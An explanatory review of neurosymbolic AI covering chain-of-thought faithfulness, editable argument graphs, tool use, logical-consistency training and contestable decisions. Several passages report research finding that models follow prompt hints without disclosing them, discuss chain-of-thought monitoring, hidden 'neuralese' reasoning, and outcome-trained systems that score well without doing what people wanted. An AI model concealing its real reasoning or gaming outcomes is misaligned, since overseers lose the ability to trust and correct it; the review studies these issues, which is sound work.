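With a chain of thought, the same model writes the steps and the answer, and it can use the whole prompt for both. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a chain as faithful when information passes from the prompt through the reasoning to the answer, and unfaithful when information can bypass the reasoning. A formula that computes the verdict from argument scores alone prevents the verdict from depending directly on the prompt. However, the model still has access to the claim when it sets the scores, so the claim can influence them directly rather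 than through the arguments.

To test whether a model's reasoning shows what led to its answer, researchers put a hint in the prompt and check whether a model that uses the hint mentions it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues, found that models often follow a hint without mentioning it. Huang and Deng report that, for some kinds of hint, the reasoning disclosed the true cause of the answer only 25% of the time. The rate depends on the model and the test. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which reasoning models were much more faithful than ordinary ones, though that comparison used only hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user.

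Many researchers nevertheless treat chain of thought as an explanation. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that a quarter of the papers it examined presented it as a way to interpret models, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems.

A model that hides its use of a hint may still write useful reasoning elsewhere. It can follow a hint without working anything out, but a hard problem may force it to use the written steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues similarly in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad for memory and planning rather than the model's account of itself, and its experiments suggest that the chain may contain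 enough information for developers to monitor models in practice.

Measurements from 2026 are mixed. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* reports that Boppana and colleagues found models often kept writing long after settling on an answer. Yu and colleagues found that rewarding a model only for correct final answers does not guarantee that its written reasoning influences those answers. But the traces that Amonkar and colleagues studied revealed which programs had copied an answer. The trace is needed because a program's source can show that it prints a fixed answer, but not where that answer came from.

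Users of Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini can't make this check because the developers release at most a summary of the reasoning. Amonkar and colleagues left these models out for the same reason. Even when the full trace is available, a model could reach an answer without writing it down, so the 77% figure may be too low.

### Which corrections are open to whom

Seeing an error is useful only if the user can do something about it. The table compares the corrections that these systems allow.

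| Correction | Example | Who could make it | What it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change an argument's score | ArgLLM, ArgRAG | Someone who can judge the argument | This claim |
| Add an argument | ArgLLM-App | Someone who knows the missing fact | This claim |
| Correct a reading of an image | VLC | Usually anyone who can see the image | This image |
| Correct a translated sentence | Logic-LM, LINC | Someone who reads logic | This problem |
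| Change a shared argument or the description of a fact | ArgEval | A specialist who understands the graph | All later cases it applies to |
| Change a rule | Amazon's service, tax program | The policy's owner, or a lawyer with a programmer | All later cases under the rule |
| Dispute a step in a chain of thought | Any chat model | Anyone | This conversation, with no guaranteed effect |
| Add training examples | Fine-tuned model | A developer | Later cases, in ways that need testing |

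The easiest corrections mostly affect a single case, while those that last usually require more skill.

A clinician or personnel manager could edit the plain-English descriptions that some of these systems use without learning logic. In ArgEval, a clearer description of one fact helped to improve results for many patients, and Amazon's service relies on similar descriptions. However, the effect of an edit depends on how the model interprets the new text, which nobody can guarantee. When a user instead changes a score in a tree-shaped graph, the formula guarantees the direction of the effect.

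Some argument graphs also let users change how much an argument matters without disputing whether it is true. Yin and colleagues illustrate this with a film recommendation that depends on acting, writing and themes. Someone who doesn't care about acting can reduce the weight of the link between acting and the recommendation while accepting that the acting is good. Their algorithm finds the weight changes needed to reach a chosen result. This is useful for personal preferences, where the user decides what the right recommendation is, but for a factual claim it would help users get the verdict they already believed.

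Large graphs and long formulas also take time to read. Freedman and colleagues suggest showing users only the arguments that most affect the claim. This would save work, but those arguments aren't always the ones most likely to be wrong.

### The missing user studies

There is very little evidence that people benefit from these controls. Freedman and colleagues planned evaluations with people but did not report any in the original study. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* also leaves such evaluations to future work, including whether people agree with the scores and whether the explanations help them decide. Yin and colleagues tested their algorithm on artificial graphs, and ArgEval's designers made its corrections themselves.

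A useful study would give people a mixture of right and wrong verdicts without telling them which were which. One group would see only the verdicts, a second would see them with a chain of thought, and a third would see them with an argument graph they could edit. The researchers would count the wrong verdicts each group corrected and the right verdicts it changed to wrong ones. They could also ask how confident people were, because a persuasive but irrelevant argument might make people more confident in a wrong verdict than no explanation would.

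## The arguments for and against keeping reasoning outside the weights

Supporters of a separate symbolic layer argue that it draws exact conclusions from rules that people can read and change. Critics argue that hand-built structure eventually limits systems that could learn more from data and computation. Many developers combine the two approaches by training models to call solvers and run code. Experiments can settle part of this disagreement, but the rest is about what developers owe the people their systems affect.

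### Exact inference, editable rules and replaceable models

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a language model cannot reason reliably by itself because it spends about the same time on every token, while some questions in logic have no upper limit on how long they take to answer. They propose using the model as an approximate source of knowledge and relying on a sound checker for guarantees. Older expert systems needed engineers to write down specialists' knowledge as rules. A model can now draft those rules, and people only have to correct them once before a planner uses them for many tasks. They also object to pipelines that use models as "glorified translators" for a solver, since a model can contribute much more and the solver has its own limits.

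VAL and Lean reject invalid plans and proofs whichever model writes them, so the case for sound checkers has held up well. The claim that language models cannot plan is now hard to defend. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than the best dedicated planner in Corrêa and colleagues' test, and a model that writes out its reasoning can use more computation on a harder problem.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, argues that Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code has vindicated the symbolic approach. Its leaked source code included a 3,167-line file of ordinary if-then rules with 486 branch points. Marcus concludes that these rules, and not scaling, made the agent better. The leak shows that such code surrounds the model, but not how much it contributes. Measuring that would require testing the same model with less code, or different models with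 the same code. Szeider compared different models with the same code in a much simpler agent, and the choice of model clearly affected the results. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, argue more modestly that scaling alone is not enough, particularly for applications that need structured knowledge and explanations.

Francesca Toni's group at Imperial College London, which developed ArgLLMs and ArgEval, is more concerned with people's control over decisions. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, including Toni, 2026) proposes a system in which a model writes the arguments, a formal procedure determines which ones to accept, and every argument links to its source text. If the system recommends a drug because it treats the patient's condition, a physician can add the argument that this patient cannot safely take it, and the procedure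 recomputes the recommendation. ArgEval extends this to corrections that also apply to later patients.

Developers can also replace the model in a pipeline without repeating any training, though the new model may be much worse at the job, as GPT-5-nano was at translating problems into logic. Chen adds that a separate solver leaves the model's existing abilities intact. Pipelines need less labelled data than training does, but developers usually still need some to choose between prompts or variants, as with ArgLLMs and ArgEval.

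### Readable reasoning as a safety measure

Some AI safety researchers want models to reason in readable form so that people can oversee them. Tamera Lanham proposed this as a research direction in August 2022, in *Externalized Reasoning Oversight*. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, by the research organisation Ought (2022), makes a related case for process-based systems, in which people divide a task into steps they understand and supervise each one. Outcome-based systems are instead trained as a whole to optimise final results. For example, an outcome-based business adviser learns from financial returns which trades, products and job candidates to choose, while a process-based one imitates decisions that look good to a human supervisor in advance, after a thorough evaluation with AI tools.

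Ought gives two reasons for supervising a system's steps rather than its outcomes. In the short term, long-range forecasts and policy decisions offer no outcomes to train on, so supervising the steps is the only option. In the long term, a powerful system that learns from outcomes might find ways to score well without doing what people wanted, with catastrophic results. *Thoughts on Process-Based Supervision* traces the idea through Holden Karnofsky to Paul Christiano, who both write about AI risk.

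Inference-time argumentation is a small test of the long-term worry. Its argument scores lost some of their meaning under outcome-based training, which used only verdicts, and regained it when training also supervised their ranking. The formula was the same in both cases, so a symbolic layer alone does not provide what Ought wants.

Current defenders of written reasoning have reasons to expect it to stay informative. According to the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, the architecture of today's models limits what they can compute internally, so sufficiently complicated computations have to pass through written text. Models also tend to write down their plans, and often fail to leave something out even when told to. The argument about architecture resembles Kambhampati and colleagues' argument about time per token, but it leads to the conclusion that hard reasoning will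 be visible, whereas they conclude that models cannot do it.

The main objection is that a capable model can still do a lot of reasoning internally. In Anthropic's *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), whether models used the reasoning they had written depended on the task and the size of the model. Developers could also build models that pass internal states from step to step without turning them into words, which researchers call "neuralese". *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* proposes designing models so that more of their reasoning appears as text. This may make the models somewhat less capable, because many decisions are easier to make than to justify.

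A symbolic layer cannot stop a model from settling on an answer before it reasons, as Amonkar and colleagues found. This matters less for a proof that Lean can check than for an argument's score, which has no independent check.

### Sutton's objection and its limits

The best-known argument against building in human knowledge comes from the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton draws four observations from 70 years of AI research:

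1. Researchers often build their own knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and they find it satisfying.
3. In the long run, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even get in the way.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach that uses much more computation, through search and learning.

In 1997, a chess program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, and Sutton finds the same pattern in speech recognition and computer vision. This happens because computation keeps getting cheaper, so a method designed for the computers of one research project will soon compete with methods that can use far more powerful computers.

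Sutton still applies the lesson to current systems. In Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025), he calls adding a "more manually crafted element" to them "probably a mistake". The same article reports a poll in which most members of a leading AI association said neural networks alone will not reach human-level intelligence, though the poll measures only opinion.

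Sutton's essay recommends search as one of its two methods, which weakens it as an argument against solvers. Planners and logic solvers are general search programs, and they too benefit from faster computers. Scientific American points out that Stockfish, the best chess program, combines a neural network with a tree of the allowed moves. A program can discover better advice on how to play chess, but more computation won't change the rules, just as it won't change what a statute says someone owes in tax. Sutton's lesson applies more directly to hand-written advice, such as ArgEval's template of critical questions, which helped some variants and harmed others.

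The same argument also applies to translating statutes by hand, which better models may take over. Strong models have already made the solver almost unnecessary on the short logic problems of 2023, though the solver still helped with chains of 14 to 17 steps. But better general models also reduce the need for specialised training, as Stein and Naik found when they compared frozen models of different sizes.

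### What gets lost between the model and the procedure

Many questions don't fit a formal language. In 1984 the computer scientist Doug Lenat began Cyc, a project to write down common sense as logical rules, such as that people love their children. Cyc now holds more than 25 million rules. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling told Scientific American that turning common sense into mathematics is "almost surely a bad idea" because such rules have too many exceptions. She recommends using symbols only where they help. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that tasks such as improving an essay have no formal test of quality, so an outside checker is of little use for them. Similarly, Nair and colleagues found that a solver helped with baggage fees but not with judging conduct at work.

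Even when a question fits, translating it can discard information, as when ArgRAG gives every passage the same starting score. Errors also accumulate when one component depends on another. Vasileiou and colleagues cite a study of essay preparation in which models did well on separate tasks but worse when each task used the previous one's output.

Critics add that separate components cannot adapt to each other. For example, a solver cannot learn to tolerate a model's mismatched names. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* showed that training through the symbolic layer can help, but only one part of that system learned at a time. Nobody has yet shown how much the parts would gain from learning together.

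### Training models to use tools

The middle position is to leave exact computation to a program and train the model to use that program well. *PruneTIR* (2026) lists prompting, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as the usual ways to teach tool use, and adds a training-free step that limits the damage from failed tool calls. *TInR* (2026) moves knowledge about the tools into the weights, so the model doesn't have to read their documentation.

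Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason why tools should help. They build on an earlier result that reinforcement learning with text alone can only change how likely a model is to write solutions it could already write. The model never produces a correct solution that has zero probability, so it never earns a reward for it. They prove that tools can make some practically unreachable solutions likely.

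Their proof uses an idealised black box. For each new input, the box returns a random string of *m* bits, and it returns the same string if it receives that input again. Suppose a solution has to contain the box's output. A model that can query the box copies the string, while the same model without access has to guess it. If *p* is the probability that the model with the tool writes the whole solution, the probability without the tool is

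*q* = *p* × 2⁻ᵐ.

With 20 bits and *p* = 0.5, the model without the tool would succeed about once in two million attempts.

The proof works because the problem leaves no other way to find the string, but in ordinary mathematics a model can often work out in text what a program would have computed. Lin and Xu also assume that the tool always gives the same output for the same call, and that both systems use the same underlying model. They reason that a model with a tool can do anything it could do without one by not calling the tool. This is possible in principle, but training may make the model less likely to solve a problem without the tool.

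A second theorem assumes a limit on the total number of tokens and covers problems that text could solve, but only at great length. A program that checks every number up to ten million takes a few dozen tokens, while writing out each check would exceed any realistic limit. The theorem doesn't count the program's running time, and it applies only when no shortcut exists. It doesn't apply to adding all the numbers up to ten million, for example, because a formula gives the sum in one line.

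To test the theory, Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B to use Python on 10,000 mathematics problems. They then gave this model and a text-only version 256 attempts at each of 512 hard problems. On 15.4% of the problems, only the Python model ever succeeded, and on 1.8%, only the text-only version did. Python also helped with problems that depend more on insight than on calculation, where the lead was about 9%. Because one success in 256 attempts counted as solving a problem, these figures measure which problems each model could solve at all, not how often a user would get the right answer. Lin and Xu describe only the Python model as trained by reinforcement learning, so training may explain part of the gap.

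Calling the tool more often did not help further. When Lin and Xu changed the training to favour earlier use of code, the model ran code an average of 3.3 times per problem instead of 1.3, but its accuracy on a 2025 competition stayed about the same.

### Simple and elaborate scaffolds

Developers also disagree about how much scaffolding (prompts, code and available tools) to put around a model that can use tools. In 2026 Szeider reported that an 800-line prompt with detailed instructions did no better than one of under 50 lines. Cutting the number of tools in Szeider's interface to solvers to six also improved reliability.

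The comparison of prompts is weaker evidence than it seems. The agent solved every problem with the short prompt, so the long prompt could not have improved the result if Szeider tested it on the same problems. The agent's lead over the best fixed sequence of prompts is more informative.

Some additions help, such as Numina-Lean-Agent's tool for writing informal proofs, or the repeated correction and memory in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*. Together, these results suggest that giving a model feedback and useful tools works better than telling it in detail how to proceed. That is close to Sutton's view, but all these agents still depend on a solver or a proof checker.

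### Moving logical constraints into the weights

One experiment directly compares a solver with training on the same task, which is to stop a model from contradicting itself. A question-answering model agreed that a sparrow is a bird and that a bird has feet, but denied that a sparrow has feet. Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, designed ConCoRD to correct such answers without changing the model:

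1. The frozen model answers a batch of questions and gives a probability for each answer.
2. A second model estimates which answers imply or contradict one another.
3. A MaxSAT solver, which looks for the best compromise among weighted constraints, chooses the final answers.

Suppose the model gives "a sparrow is a bird" a probability of 0.9 and "a sparrow has feet" a probability of 0.4. The second model is 90% sure that the first statement implies the second. Accepting a statement with probability *p* contributes a factor of *p*/(1 − *p*), rejecting it contributes 1, and breaking the implication contributes 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Leaving out some adjustments, the four options score as follows:

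- Accepting both statements gives 9 × 0.67, or 6.
- Accepting only "is a bird" gives 9 × 0.1, or 0.9.
- Accepting only "has feet" gives 0.67.
- Rejecting both gives 1.

The solver accepts both, which corrects the answer about feet.

Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, instead train the constraints into the weights, so no solver runs after training. Their LoCo-LMs are trained with a loss equal to −log of the probability that a constraint holds. With the same numbers, the probability that a sparrow is a bird without feet, which the constraint forbids, is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The constraint therefore holds with a probability of 0.46, and the loss is about 0.78. The model could reduce this loss by lowering the probability it assigns to sparrows being birds. A stricter version prevents this by using known facts. If sparrows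 are known to be birds, only the case where both statements are true counts, so the probability is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and the loss is about 1.02.

Both methods used Macaw-Large, a model with 770 million parameters, and the same collection of 1,072 labelled facts. ConCoRD used the facts only to tune two settings. The test used 12,636 other facts. About 90% of the facts are false, so the table gives F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall on the true ones. Consistency is the share of applicable implications that the model's answers satisfy.

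| Method | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| ConCoRD | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, premises only | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| LoCo-LM, premises only | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, random 10% of facts | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| LoCo-LM, random 10% of facts | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, random 75% of facts | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| LoCo-LM, random 75% of facts | 0.95 | 0.98 |

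"Premises only" means that training included the facts from which the rules start, but not those that appear only as conclusions. In that setting, ordinary fine-tuning failed because the model learned to call almost everything false. The LoCo-LM clearly beat the solver, ConCoRD, and finished the test faster, in 2,405 seconds compared with 3,669. But ordinary fine-tuning on a random tenth of the facts, roughly 100 of them, did about as well as ConCoRD on this task. Calanzone and colleagues suspect that training worked so well partly because the test facts resembled the training facts.

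A solver can reconcile only the answers it receives in one call, so the model may contradict itself in the next. Training improves consistency across calls, but the improvement may not extend to kinds of constraint the model wasn't trained on. When Calanzone and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B only on implications, its factual score reached 0.98, but its consistency between statements and their negations fell from 0.34 to 0.01. Training on both implication and negation constraints raised that consistency to 0.82 but lowered the factual score to 0.75. A developer who later finds another constraint has to train the model again, whereas the method of Mitchell and colleagues allows new information to be added as a statement before the solver runs. The two methods can also be used together.

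All these models are small and old by current standards, so the scores are weak evidence of how often a current model contradicts itself. But the difference between changing the weights and changing the solver's input does not depend on the model's age.

### Disagreements about facts and about what users are owed

Further experiments could show how far a solver's advantage shrinks as models improve, whether models have to write out hard reasoning, and how much components gain from training together, but not how much accuracy a lender should give up so that applicants can challenge the reasons for its decisions.

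*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) uses a set of loan rules to illustrate how people could contest a system's decisions. Someone who has a job and no career breaks counts as continuously employed, and only continuously employed people get a loan. An applicant who took parental leave could dispute the refusal, or the way the rules treated the leave. A regulator could dispute the rule as it applies to everyone. The applicant can challenge the refusal without knowing the reason for it, but the other two challenges require an explanation of how the system decides.

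Leofante and colleagues base their case partly on law. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, lists the right "to contest the decision" among the safeguards for automated decisions. That wording does not require a symbolic layer, and a lender might comply by having a person review refused applications. Leofante and colleagues want more than this, including systems that can change their reasoning after a successful challenge. If an end-to-end model made fewer mistakes, someone who thinks applicants are owed only an accurate decision and a review could reasonably prefer it, while someone who thinks they are owed the actual reasons could reject it however accurate it was.

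Whether the controls work in practice also has to be tested. Vasileiou and colleagues want studies of whether people and systems together make fewer errors than either alone, how easily people find and correct mistakes, and whether inspecting and correcting the arguments takes longer than making the decision without the system. If it does take longer, busy doctors and loan officers will probably skip the inspection.
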